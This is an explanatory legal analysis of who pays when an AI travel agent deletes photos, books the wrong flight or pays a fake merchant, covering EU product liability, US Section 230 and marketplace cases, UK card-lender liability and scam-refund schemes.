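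The definition's wording fits parcels much better than downloads. Storing a file is not normally called warehousing, and sending a copy leaves the original in place. The definition also excludes postal, parcel and freight services, which suggests that lawmakers had physical goods in mind. They expressly included software in the definition of a product, so they could have added hosting and downloads to this list if they had meant to cover them.

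#### The store as distributor

A distributor is any business in the supply chain, other than the manufacturer or importer, that makes the product available on the market, which means supplying it in the course of business for distribution or use. An app store that lists the travel app, delivers it and often sells the subscription comes close to this definition.

The store's best reply is that the directive has a separate rule for online platforms. The preamble distinguishes a platform that acts as a distributor from one that plays a "mere intermediary role" between traders and consumers. The separate rule would have little purpose if every platform that helped to supply a product were a distributor.

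That reply works well for a website that only displays other companies' offers, but less well for a store that delivers the software and makes the purchase contract in its own name. The user therefore has a better argument that the store is a distributor than that it is an importer, at least where the store handles billing. If the developer handles billing, the store still delivers the app but looks more like an intermediary.

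#### The store as online platform

A store that is not an economic operator can still be liable as a platform, on the same conditions as a distributor, but only if it also meets the average consumer test in the Digital Services Act. An ordinary product page that clearly names the developer would probably not meet that test, so the user would recover nothing from the store as a platform.

A company's liability could depend on whether it counts as a distributor or a platform. A platform can avoid liability by making the developer's identity clear, but a distributor can be liable even if everyone knew that another company had made the app.

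#### Naming someone else within a month

If the store is a distributor, a user can ask it to identify either a liable business in the EU or the distributor that supplied it with the product. The store is not liable under this rule if it names one within a month of receiving the request.

Giving the user the developer's address abroad should not be enough, because the developer is outside the EU and, as the manufacturer, does not meet the definition of a distributor. This makes the rule much stronger than the duty to check traders' identities, which a store can fulfil by identifying the foreign developer. If the developer has no importer or representative in the EU, the store may have nobody to name. Hogan Lovells similarly says that marketplaces may become the main target of claims when no business in the EU can be identified.

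An app store could avoid liability by requiring every foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU before listing an app. If the store then received a claim, it would give the user the representative's name, and the user could sue the representative as if it were the manufacturer. But the representative does not have to be insured or able to pay, so one with an office in Dublin and €2,000 in the bank would be enough to protect the store.

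A store that misses the deadline could find it hard to defend the claim. Hogan Lovells points out that platforms and distributors usually lack the technical records needed to rebut a presumption of defect. The store also could not argue that the app was safe when the store approved it if a later update within the developer's control made it harmful, because Article 11(2) applies to every economic operator.

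### The €600 photo claim with dates

Suppose the developer first offers the agent in the EU on 1 February 2027 and the user subscribes on 1 March. The photos are private, and the user has no backup.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 April 2027 | The agent deletes the photos |
| 20 April 2027 | A specialist restores them for €600 and reports that the agent deleted them |
| 3 May 2027 | The store receives a request to name a liable business in the EU |
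| 3 June 2027 | The store's month ends |
| 20 April 2030 | The user's time to sue the developer probably runs out |
| 1 February 2037 | The right to compensation ends unless the user has sued |

The 2030 date comes from a three-year limit, which starts when the user knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable business. For a claim against the store as distributor, the three years arguably start on 3 June 2027, because the store became liable only when it failed to answer. The ten-year limit starts when the product reaches the market, whether or not the user has discovered the defect.

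The user has a strong claim against the developer for the whole €600. The destruction of private data counts as damage under the directive, the specialist's invoice proves the loss, and the agent's failure to ask before deleting suggests a defect. The directive also prevents the developer from limiting this liability by contract, so the exclusion for lost data and the liability cap in Apple's standard licence cannot reduce a successful claim.

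If the store doesn't answer by 3 June, the user can try to claim the €600 from it instead, but must first persuade a court that the store is a distributor. Suing the store also makes the log harder to obtain, because the developer has the log and the disclosure rule covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The user should therefore request the log under data protection law before choosing whom to sue.

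A store that paid the €600 could try to recover it from the developer under their agreement, perhaps by deducting it from the developer's future subscription income. The user would already have been paid, and the store would bear the risk that a small foreign developer could not repay it.

### Agents released before December 2026 and updated later

Many of the agents people will use in 2027 were on the market before the new rules began to apply. The 1985 rules still cover products that reached the EU market before 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach it "after" that date. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* repeats this wording. Read literally, neither set of rules covers a product released on 9 December itself. The German bill closes this gap by applying the old law only to products released up to the end of 8 December.

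Software creates a larger uncertainty about which rules apply. EU product law normally treats each unit of a product as reaching the market separately, so a kettle first sold in 2027 falls under the new rules even if the model dates from 2025. Suppose the travel app first appeared in the EU in June 2025, the developer updated it in January 2027 and the user subscribed in March 2027. If each new subscription counted as a separate product, the new directive would protect the user. But the developer could argue that an online service is a single product, which reached the market when its first EU customer could use it.

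On the developer's view, an ordinary update, such as a correction to the calendar or a faster search page, would leave the agent under the 1985 rules. Under the preamble, updates that do not substantially modify a product leave its ten-year period unchanged, which suggests that they do not create a new product either.

The directive treats a substantially modified product as a new product. Product safety law may define which changes are substantial. Where it does not, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

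If the 2025 app only recommended flights and the January update let it buy tickets and delete files, both conditions are probably met. Replacing the AI model with a newer one is harder to classify. The new model may make the agent behave very differently, but the developer could argue that the old rules still apply if its first risk assessment said it would change models regularly. A vague sentence about future models should not, however, cover a new power to delete files. Under the preamble, an AI system's continuous learning can also amount to a substantial modification, even without a formal update.

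A developer might also make the weaker argument that the directive doesn't cover an older product modified after the deadline. The directive applies to products "placed" on the market after that date, whereas the preamble describes a modified product as "made available" when it is modified. The argument is weak because the preamble also calls such a product new, and the directive gives it a new ten-year liability period.

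A claim for photos deleted by an AI agent could depend on dates, because they determine whether the 1985 rules or the revised directive applies. The 1985 rules did not expressly cover software or data, so a user whose agent remained under them would first have to argue that the agent was a product and that deleting photos damaged property. A careful user would save evidence of when the agent gained the ability to delete files, such as the app store's version history.

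### How far member states have adopted the rules

Member states had to bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. They generally cannot offer more or less protection than the directive on matters it covers, so national laws should become similar, though at different speeds.

Germany met the deadline. The government sent its bill to parliament in February 2026. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the final vote for 8 October, and Nicolas reports that parliament passed the law that month and that it applies from 9 December. The law is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989.

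Austria was late to implement the directive. Its draft law was open for comments until 12 November, and on 4 December Januschewsky reported that the government had still not submitted a bill to parliament. Januschewsky, who builds his own software, argues that product liability matters more to small firms like his than the EU's AI Act does.

The delay affects users because a directive binds member states and generally cannot by itself impose obligations on private companies. Until Austria adopts its law, an Austrian user with deleted photos would have to sue the developer under the existing Austrian rules, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. If that fails, the user might be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for adopting the rules late, but recovering €600 by suing a government would be difficult.

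## When US law treats a store or payment processor as more than a neutral host

US law does not set an order in which businesses become liable, as the EU's product liability directive does. Whether an app store has to pay for an agent's mistake depends mostly on state law, which can differ between California and Texas. Stores also have a federal defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which can end a case before a court examines who was at fault.

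Suppose a Californian has the same four losses as the EU user, kept in euros for comparison. To get money from the store, the Californian must overcome its Section 230 defence and also find a law that makes the store liable. Plaintiffs sometimes overcome the defence and still lose most of their claims.

### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". If a diner posts a false review saying that a restaurant poisoned people, the restaurant can sue the diner but not the review site. Section 230 protects the site even if it knows the review is false, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act gives less protection to a site that knows.

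Most disputes are about whether a claim treats the service as a publisher. Judge Edward Davila explains the test in *In re Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He follows the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, and asks where the company's legal duty comes from and what it requires. Section 230 bars the claim if the duty comes from publishing, or if the company could comply only by monitoring other people's content.

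Several kinds of legal duty fall outside Section 230's protection. A woman could sue Yahoo for breaking a promise to take down offensive profiles of her, although she could not sue it for negligently failing to remove them. Parents could sue Snap over a filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because Snap had designed the filter. Santa Monica could bar HomeAway, a holiday rental site, from completing bookings for unregistered homes, because the rule concerned bookings rather than listings.

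An app store that promised to compensate anyone whose files an agent deleted would therefore have to keep its promise. A general claim that the store is safe may not be enough to make it liable. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit accusing Google of falsely advertising Google Play as safe while the store carried fraudulent cryptocurrency apps. The judge found that Section 230 barred the claims but let the plaintiffs try again.

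### Whether an agent's act is content

Section 230 covers information that somebody else provided. The travel app's developer would struggle to use it, because its own software chose the Saturday flight. Under the act, anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information is a provider of it, so the developer could not gain protection by blaming the company that supplied the AI model.

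Recent cases over scam advertisements on Meta's platforms show how an AI tool can weaken the defence. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026) reports that a federal court in California let investors sue Meta in March 2026 because they alleged that scammers had used Meta's generative AI tools. In what appears to be a separate case, a judge dismissed similar claims because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the advertisements (Eslinger, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*, 2026).

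The app store has a stronger Section 230 defense than the developer because it built neither the agent nor the model. But the user could argue that Section 230 doesn't apply because the claim is about what the software did. An order the agent sends to an airline is literally information, but the store doesn't publish it, and deleting a photo doesn't communicate anything to anyone.

The store would answer that it only distributed another company's app, and that distributing apps is publishing. This is a strong answer. In the litigation over casino-style games, both sides accepted that the apps were information provided by other companies. According to Apple's appeal brief (2026), the plaintiffs also gave up any claim that Apple was liable merely for distributing the apps.

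Courts have not settled whether an AI system's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free speech group FIRE, quotes a Florida judge who was "not prepared to hold" that it is. She was considering the First Amendment rather than Section 230, whose term "information" may cover more than speech.

### When a marketplace counts as the seller

In most states, a business that sells a defective product is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for the harm even if it was careful. Courts disagree on whether this rule covers Amazon when another company sells the product through Amazon's website.

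Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from a Hong Kong company. Amazon took her payment and shipped the battery from its own warehouse in Amazon packaging. The battery exploded and burned her. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it had put itself between seller and buyer and controlled the sale. The court also rejected Amazon's Section 230 defence because the claim rested on Amazon's role in supplying the battery, not on the listing's content.

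California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision. In 2021 another California appeals court allowed a similar claim over a hoverboard that the outside seller, not Amazon, had shipped, so Amazon can be liable in California without having handled the product.

The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result that year in *Amazon v. McMillan*. A toddler had swallowed a battery from a remote control that her father bought from an outside seller. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote, much as it had Bolger's battery. But the court held that a company that never owned the product is not a "seller" under the Texas product liability statute, even if it controls payment and delivery.

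An app store would probably not be a seller under the Texas rule, because developers license their apps to users without first transferring ownership to the store. California's approach is better for the travel app's user because the store decides which apps to list, takes the payment and keeps a commission. The developer is also small, based abroad and hard to reach, as Bolger's seller was.

However, Bolger's battery was a physical object that Amazon could not publish. An app is information, so a store has a much better argument that supplying it counts as publishing. Bolger also suffered burns, while US product liability law, like the EU directive, generally excludes purely financial losses. That rules out claims for the €900 and the €300. It is less clear whether deleted photos count as damaged property.

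### When the store takes the payment

Apple, Google and Meta have all distributed "social casino" apps, in which people spend real money on chips to play virtual slot machines but can never cash out their winnings. Players began suing the three companies in 2021, arguing that the games were illegal gambling and that the companies had processed the payments and kept 30%. One plaintiff estimated that he had spent $220,000. In *Plaintiffs-Appellees' Response Brief* (Balabanian, Logan and colleagues, 2026), the players' lawyers compare the companies to a casino's "cashier's cage".

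In 2022 Judge Davila ruled that Section 230 barred claims over promoting the casino-style apps and helping their developers earn more, but not claims over processing payments. An appeal failed on procedural grounds, and in September 2025 he reached the same conclusion about payments. He called payment processing "a generic business activity common to virtually all companies", like hiring workers or paying taxes. A law against processing gambling payments would also apply to PayPal and Stripe, which are not publishers.

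Davila also found that the companies could obey such a law without inspecting any apps. They could stop processing payments and let developers use another payment company, even if this cost them billions in commission.

The ruling did not make the companies liable, and many of the claims failed for other reasons:

- In nine of the states involved, gambling laws let a player recover money only from a "winner". The stores did not qualify because their commission did not depend on the result of any spin.
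- Kentucky's law was an exception, because that state's highest court counts anyone who takes a share of the lost money as a winner.
- The racketeering claims failed partly because processing payments did not give the stores a part in directing the casinos' business.
- Most of the consumer protection claims survived, but the parties had barely argued some of the main issues.

#### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit agreed to hear the companies' appeal and had apparently not decided it by early December 2026. Apple argues that publishers have always collected money for a work, taken a cut and passed the rest to its creator. It also argues that selling chips is unlawful only because of what players do with them inside an app, so it would have to inspect the apps to know which payments to refuse.

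The second argument is stronger. Somebody has to check the app to tell a payment for casino chips from a payment for virtual invitation cards. Davila acknowledged that no precedent explained when monitoring is necessary, and that another court might have disagreed with him. His alternative, letting someone else handle payments, has become more realistic since Apple had to let US apps link to outside checkouts.

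Digital rights groups disagree about whether app stores should lose legal protection because they process payments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warns that if they do, every platform that handles money for online content will have a reason to censor it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sides against the stores, saying in *Section 230 Does Not Immunize App Stores for Selling Illegal Casino Chips* (2026) that a win for them would give them an immunity that other payment processors lack.

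Davila expressly allowed an immediate appeal, which is unusual. In August 2026, in California's case against Meta, the Ninth Circuit held that companies cannot immediately appeal a ruling that denies them Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the decision because services will face longer and more expensive lawsuits. Some stores may prefer to settle, even in cases they would eventually have won.

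A settlement may still leave most of the cost with developers. In 2026, Amazon reached a tentative deal to settle a similar suit over casino apps. According to Law360's *Amazon's Deal To End Gambling Suit Draws App Makers' Ire*, the developers objected that Amazon would pay $2.5 million while they could still owe $140 million.

### When a payment company enables someone else's wrong

Payment companies rarely have a contract with the people their merchants harm, so those people have to argue that the payment company helped the merchant do wrong.

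Perfect 10, a publisher of nude photographs, sued Visa, Mastercard and their banks for processing payments to websites that sold copies of its pictures. It said it had repeatedly told them about the websites and they had kept processing the payments. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the payment companies by two votes to one. The majority said the card companies had not materially contributed to the infringement, because websites could copy and distribute the pictures without any payment. The dissenting judge replied that the websites were selling the pictures, and that payment is part of a sale. Section 230 did not block the copyright claims because it excludes intellectual property law.

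*Fleites v. MindGeek* tests a similar argument under a law on sex trafficking, which lets victims sue companies that knowingly benefit from a trafficking venture. Serena Fleites says that her boyfriend coerced her into making sexual videos as a young teenager and uploaded them to Pornhub. She sued Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, and Visa in 2021. Visa has alternately lost and won:

| Date | Ruling on Visa |
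|---|---|
| July 2022 | Judge Cormac Carney keeps Visa in the case |
| September 2025 | Judge Wesley Hsu is reported to have dismissed all claims against Visa |
| July 2026 | Hsu allows trafficking and unfair competition claims in a later complaint, and permanently dismisses the conspiracy claim |

In 2022, Judge Carney found that the complaint adequately alleged a conspiracy to profit from the abuse, The Washington Times (2022) reported. Three years later, Judge Hsu found that the allegations did not show that Visa was liable as a direct beneficiary, according to Buchalter's *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025). In the July 2026 ruling, Hsu repeated a sentence from the first decision, that "Visa's conduct enabled MindGeek to monetize trafficking content". The plaintiffs also accuse Visa of excusing MindGeek from Visa's merchant standards because of MindGeek's transaction volume, Payments Dive reported.

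Hsu has found only that the plaintiffs may try to prove Visa did any of this, not that it did. He also dismissed the claims against Colbeck Capital Management and related finance companies, despite their financial connection to MindGeek, in the *Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2026).

State officials can sue payment companies too. New York's attorney general has sued the operator of Zelle, a service for sending money between bank accounts, for alleged fraud. In July 2026 a New York court let nearly all of her claims go forward, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026). As in *Fleites*, the court ruled only on whether the allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed.

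### When a company helps build the AI product

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with a chatbot on the app Character.AI. His mother sued the app's developer and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed nearly all her claims to continue. The judge rejected, at this stage, the developer's argument that software is not a product under strict liability law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) notes that the judge linked the boy's harmful conversations to alleged defects in the app's design.

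The judge allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, although Google had neither published the app under its own name nor sold it to the boy. The allegations that persuaded her, according to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, were that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, contributed technology to the app's design, and taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

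The companies agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling. Other judges may find it persuasive, but it does not bind them. The alleged facts were also unusual, because Google's engineers had developed the technology before leaving to found the company. A model supplier that rents the same model to thousands of developers through a standard connection has done much less to shape any one app.

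#### State law and the AI LEAD Act

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI itself caused the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). A store that only lists an agent has done none of these things, and it would probably blame the developer rather than the AI anyway.

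The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan bill that senators introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide. Developers would be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*, a "deployer" could be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

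Whether the AI LEAD Act covers app stores depends on how it defines developers and deployers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* describes a developer as someone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" the system, and a deployer as someone who "uses or operates" it. A store that lists an app and delivers a copy does not obviously use or operate it. A store whose own assistant ran the travel agent for the user would be much closer to a deployer.

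A store that counted as a deployer might still be dismissed from the case. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could ask for dismissal if the developer is available and solvent. That condition would help the travel app's user, because the app's developer may be neither available nor solvent. But PolicySoup's bill-tracker page, *AI LEAD Act*, shows the bill still in committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

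### The store in the travel case

These rulings apply different laws, so a fact that matters in one case may be irrelevant in another. Four facts come up repeatedly:

| Fact about the company | Helped the plaintiff | Was not enough | The store in the travel case |
|---|---|---|---|
| It controlled the transaction | *Bolger*, casino payments | *McMillan* | Controls the subscription but not the flight |
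| It took a share of the money | *Bolger*, Kentucky's gambling law | Gambling laws in nine other states | Commission on €20 a month |
| It knew about the wrong | *Fleites* in 2026, as alleged | *Perfect 10* | Reviewed the app, but probably did not know it would delete photos |
| It contributed to the design | *Garcia* | Business support for casino apps | General tools for developers, unless it also supplied the model |

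The store has most control over the €20 subscription, but the casino ruling does little to help the user recover it. Davila allowed claims over payments that were allegedly illegal in themselves. Apple says the players admitted that it could lawfully process a subscription to the *New York Times*, and a subscription to a travel agent is just as lawful. The ruling would matter more if the agent placed bets in a state that bans online gambling. The store would be responsible for its own billing if it charged the user without consent, as in the FTC's cases over children's purchases.

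The store can say that it took no part in the €900 purchase. Apple's in-app payment system cannot be used to buy a flight, because it excludes physical goods and services. If the same company also runs the wallet, it did help with the payment, but *Perfect 10* and *Fleites* both concern help for a wrongdoer, and the airline did nothing wrong. The agent made the mistake, and the wallet company had no reason to know about it.

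The fake merchant did wrong, so the €300 payment fits those cases better. The reasoning in *Perfect 10* is also weaker here, because a website can copy a picture without a payment, but this fraud consisted of taking the payment. The user would still need a law that makes a payment company liable for the fraud, and probably evidence that the company knew about this merchant. The trafficking law in *Fleites* does not cover a fake hotel.

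A claim for conversion, which means wrongfully taking or keeping someone else's property, might work against a company that still has the money. Mealey's *Judge Dismisses All Claims Except Conversion In Google Gift Card Scam Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge dismissed several claims in a suit over scams involving Google Play gift cards, but not those related to conversion. A conversion claim would be harder to make against the store in the travel case because it never held the €300.

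Whether the user can recover the €600 for the photos could depend on who supplied the model. If the user sues Google for distributing the agent through Google Play, Google can rely on Section 230. If the agent runs on Google's Gemini model, the user can instead sue Google as the maker of a defective component, and Google could not claim that its own model is another company's content. The user would have to show that the model was defective or that Google took a substantial part in building it into the agent. If the developer only rented Gemini and forgot to make the agent ask before deleting files, this claim would probably fail too.

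## Laws that already make an intermediary pay for someone else's wrong

In most of the American cases, the injured person had to show that the store or payment company had done something wrong itself or had helped a wrongdoer. Some statutes don't require this. If a British shopper pays for a £600 sofa by credit card and the shop goes bankrupt before delivering it, the bank that issued the card owes the shopper £600, even though it did nothing wrong.

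Laws that make an intermediary pay for someone else's wrong already cover credit cards and bank transfers, and the EU is about to add one for online platforms. Several US states have also put duties on app stores, though for a different purpose. Lawmakers did not have AI agents in mind when they wrote any of these laws. To test the British laws, suppose that the travel app's user lives in Britain and has the same losses, again in euros.

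### When the card lender answers for the seller

Section 75 of the UK's *Consumer Credit Act 1974* makes credit card issuers liable for what sellers do. Practical Law's *Connected lender liability under section 75 of the CCA* (2016) traces the section to the Crowther Committee's 1971 report on consumer credit, which recommended that lenders be liable alongside suppliers for purchases on credit. The committee thought that a lender and a shop offering credit together were in effect running a joint venture, and that the lender could put more pressure on a bad shop than a customer could.

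A customer who has a claim against the supplier for misrepresentation or breach of contract has "a like claim" against the lender. The two are jointly and severally liable, so the customer can demand the whole sum from either and does not have to sue the supplier first. The lender can then recover what it paid, plus reasonable legal costs, from the supplier. It bears the loss only if the supplier has no money or has disappeared.

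According to the consumer group Which?'s *Consumer Credit Act*, the item must cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. These limits apply to the item's price rather than the amount charged to the card, so paying a £50 deposit by credit card on the £600 sofa makes the lender liable for the full loss. Debit cards do not qualify because the bank lends nothing.

The law firm Edwin Coe's *Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974* explains that the section requires a three-way link between customer, supplier and lender, which can break if another business takes the payment and passes it on. In a case against the Office of Fair Trading, banks argued that the section did not apply to modern card networks, where the customer's bank never deals with the merchant. They lost that argument, and in 2007 the House of Lords ruled that the section also covers purchases abroad.

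Section 75 works partly because the lender can usually pass the cost to the merchant through a chargeback and because the £100 floor keeps out small complaints. But the lender is liable only for a supplier's wrong. The airline supplied a valid ticket for the flight the agent ordered, so the user has no claim against the airline and therefore none against the lender.

The developer is also a supplier, and its agent did make a mistake, but the €20 monthly subscription is too cheap to qualify. If the user had paid the developer £150 by credit card for a year's subscription, the price would be high enough, and the lender would be liable for the same damages as the developer. Those could include the €900 if the user proved that booking the wrong day broke the contract. A user who bought the same annual plan through an app store would first have to establish whether the supplier was the store's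 company or the developer.

The lender could also be liable if the developer bought the ticket with its own money and charged the user's credit card €900. The developer would then have sold a Friday booking and supplied a Saturday one. Whether section 75 covers the agent's mistake can therefore depend on how the developer bills for its service, which is unrelated to how badly the agent behaved.

### The American right to withhold payment

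US law gives credit card users a weaker version of this right. Under Regulation Z, as reproduced in govinfo's *12 CFR § 1026.12* (2012), a cardholder can raise against the card issuer "all claims (other than tort claims) and defenses" arising from a purchase if the merchant has failed to resolve the problem. Torts are civil wrongs outside contract, including deceit, so a cardholder who never got the hotel room they paid for should claim breach of contract rather than fraud.

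The cardholder can withhold only what they still owe for the purchase, plus finance charges on it. Someone who charged $300 for the room and still owes $120 of that can withhold $120. Someone who pays the whole bill every month has nothing left to withhold, so they have less protection than someone who carries a balance.

The statute also requires the cardholder to first try in good faith to settle the matter with the merchant. The purchase must have cost more than $50 and taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. The price and distance limits don't apply to some purchases, such as those where the issuer and the merchant belong to the same group.

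The distance rule made sense when people handed their cards to local shopkeepers. Regulators let state law decide where an online purchase takes place. An agent makes the location harder to determine, since the user may be in Ohio, the agent on a server in Virginia and the hotel's website somewhere else. A US user charged for a hotel that does not exist is usually better off using the separate right to dispute charges for undelivered goods and services, provided they meet its 60-day deadline.

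The wrong flight fails here for the same reason as in Britain, because the airline kept its side of the contract.

### Britain's repayment of scam victims

Neither card rule helps people who send money straight from their bank account. Suppose a fraudster poses as a customer's builder and emails new bank details, and the customer transfers £5,000. The customer authorised the payment, so the rules on unauthorised payments do not require a refund. This is called an authorised push payment (APP) scam in Britain.

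Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 20 (July 2024)* (2024) has required payment firms to repay most victims of these scams. The victim reports the scam to the firm that sent the money, which must repay the victim and can then recover half from the firm that received the money. Firms do not have to repay more than £85,000 per claim, and they may deduct an excess of up to £100.

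The duty covers only transfers between UK accounts over Faster Payments, the country's instant payment system. A parallel scheme covers large same-day transfers. The duty does not cover card payments, transfers abroad or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. It also excludes civil disputes, such as a disagreement with a genuine builder about poor work, but the payment firm has to show that a claim is only a civil dispute, according to the law firm Tenet Law's *When is an APP scam not an APP scam*.

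A firm can also refuse to pay if the customer did not take enough care, for instance by ignoring a specific warning. It can't refuse some vulnerable customers on this ground or deduct the excess from what it pays them.

#### What happened to the money and to the fraud

In the first 18 months, firms repaid £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims they accepted as eligible, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They closed 82% of claims within five business days.

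The share of losses repaid looks smaller when the total includes losses that the duty does not cover. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that repayment rose from 54% of all confirmed losses to 65%. Individual firms repaid from 21% to 94%. Some of that range comes from poor record-keeping, but firms also differ in how strictly they judge whether customers took enough care. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims on that ground, while others rejected none.

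The monthly value of these scams was also about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a drop of £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The total they repaid to victims did not change, because they repaid a larger share of a smaller total loss.

Before October 2024, the firms where fraudsters kept their accounts had little financial reason to look for them. After that, the firms owed half of each eligible loss. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%.

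This is good evidence that the duty changed behaviour, though not proof. The duty applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison, and firms with unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average anyway. The data also exclude slow scams, such as fake investments, that victims had not yet noticed.

Some fraudsters probably switched to overseas payments and cryptocurrency exchanges. Between 2023 and 2025, reported losses from scams that sent money abroad grew from £21 million to £60 million, and scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from roughly £59 million to £153 million. Frontier Economics could not estimate how much of these increases the new duty caused.

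Critics had expected people to become careless once somebody else bore their losses. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care, but some told Frontier Economics that it was hard to reject claims on this ground even when they thought a customer had been careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the protection, so it cannot have made most people careless. People may become more careless as more of them learn about it.

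The duty does not cover misexecution. If an agent mistakenly books a Saturday flight from a real airline, nobody has deceived anyone, so the payment firm has no fraudster to look for.

### When a platform has to repay the bank

Many scams begin on a social network or a website, whose owner pays nothing when a bank refunds the victim. In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, a statement on the British results, the Payment Systems Regulator's managing director, David Geale, called for a "step-change" by technology and telecoms companies. Britain has so far asked these companies to act against fraud but not to contribute to refunds. The regulator plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use most.

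Under the agreed text of the EU's Payment Services Regulation, according to the law firm William Fry, an online platform will have to compensate a payment firm that has refunded a defrauded customer if the platform was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The customer deals only with the payment firm, which pays the refund first and then claims the money from the platform.

Another law firm, Freshfields, describes the companies that owe this compensation as hosting providers that store illegal content. That group is wider than online platforms, which EU law defines as hosts that also spread their users' content to the public. By Freshfields' description, a company that only rents server space to a fake hotel's website could owe money too. Lawmakers discussed broader liability for large technology companies but did not adopt it. Agence Europe's *Payment services* reported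 that René Repasi, one of Parliament's negotiators, still called the deal a "win for the Parliament".

Both sides could accept the rule because it applies only when the platform knows about the content. A platform does not have to inspect every page in advance, and the Digital Services Act already gives it a reason to act on warnings. But the platform owes nothing for victims who paid before anyone reported the page.

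The rule also applies only if the bank has refunded the customer. The regulation provides refunds when a fraudster initiates the payment or impersonates the bank, and a convincing fake hotel fits neither case well. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* mentions that a payment firm without appropriate fraud prevention will have to cover its customers' losses. The user might rely on this if the bank had ignored obvious signs that the merchant was fake.

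An app store could be liable to a bank under this rule if it kept listing a fraudulent app after a warning. The travel app is not fraudulent, so a store that lists it owes the bank nothing for the wrong flight.

None of this is law yet. Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The member states adopted it on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. A few days later, Parliament still had to give it a second reading before it could be signed and published (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The rules will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication (Radiocor, *Ue*). Even if the EU published the regulation in January 2027, banks could not use the new right before July 2028.

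### Age checks at the app store

Several American states have required app stores to help protect children. Utah passed the first app store accountability act in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. These laws require a store to check each account holder's age, link a child's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before the child downloads an app or buys something in it. The store must also tell the developer the user's age group. California chose a lighter system, due to start in January 2027, in which the person setting up a device enters the user's age and nobody has to verify it.

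Legislators put this duty on app stores because a store already has the user's account, payment card and often family settings, so one check can serve thousands of apps. Unlike the payment schemes, the duty makes a store liable for its own failure to check, not for another company's wrong.

Texas's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Austin, blocked it nine days earlier in lawsuits brought by a technology trade group and students. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment because it restricted minors' access to nearly every kind of app, including news and books. He compared it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door and ask parents before selling a child a book. The Supreme Court had upheld another Texas age-check law six months earlier, but that law covered only websites with a large share of sexual material.

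Pitman's ruling was preliminary, and Texas appealed. He objected to a barrier between people and lawful speech. A duty to repay money after an agent's mistake would not create such a barrier, although a store might still argue that Section 230 protects it.

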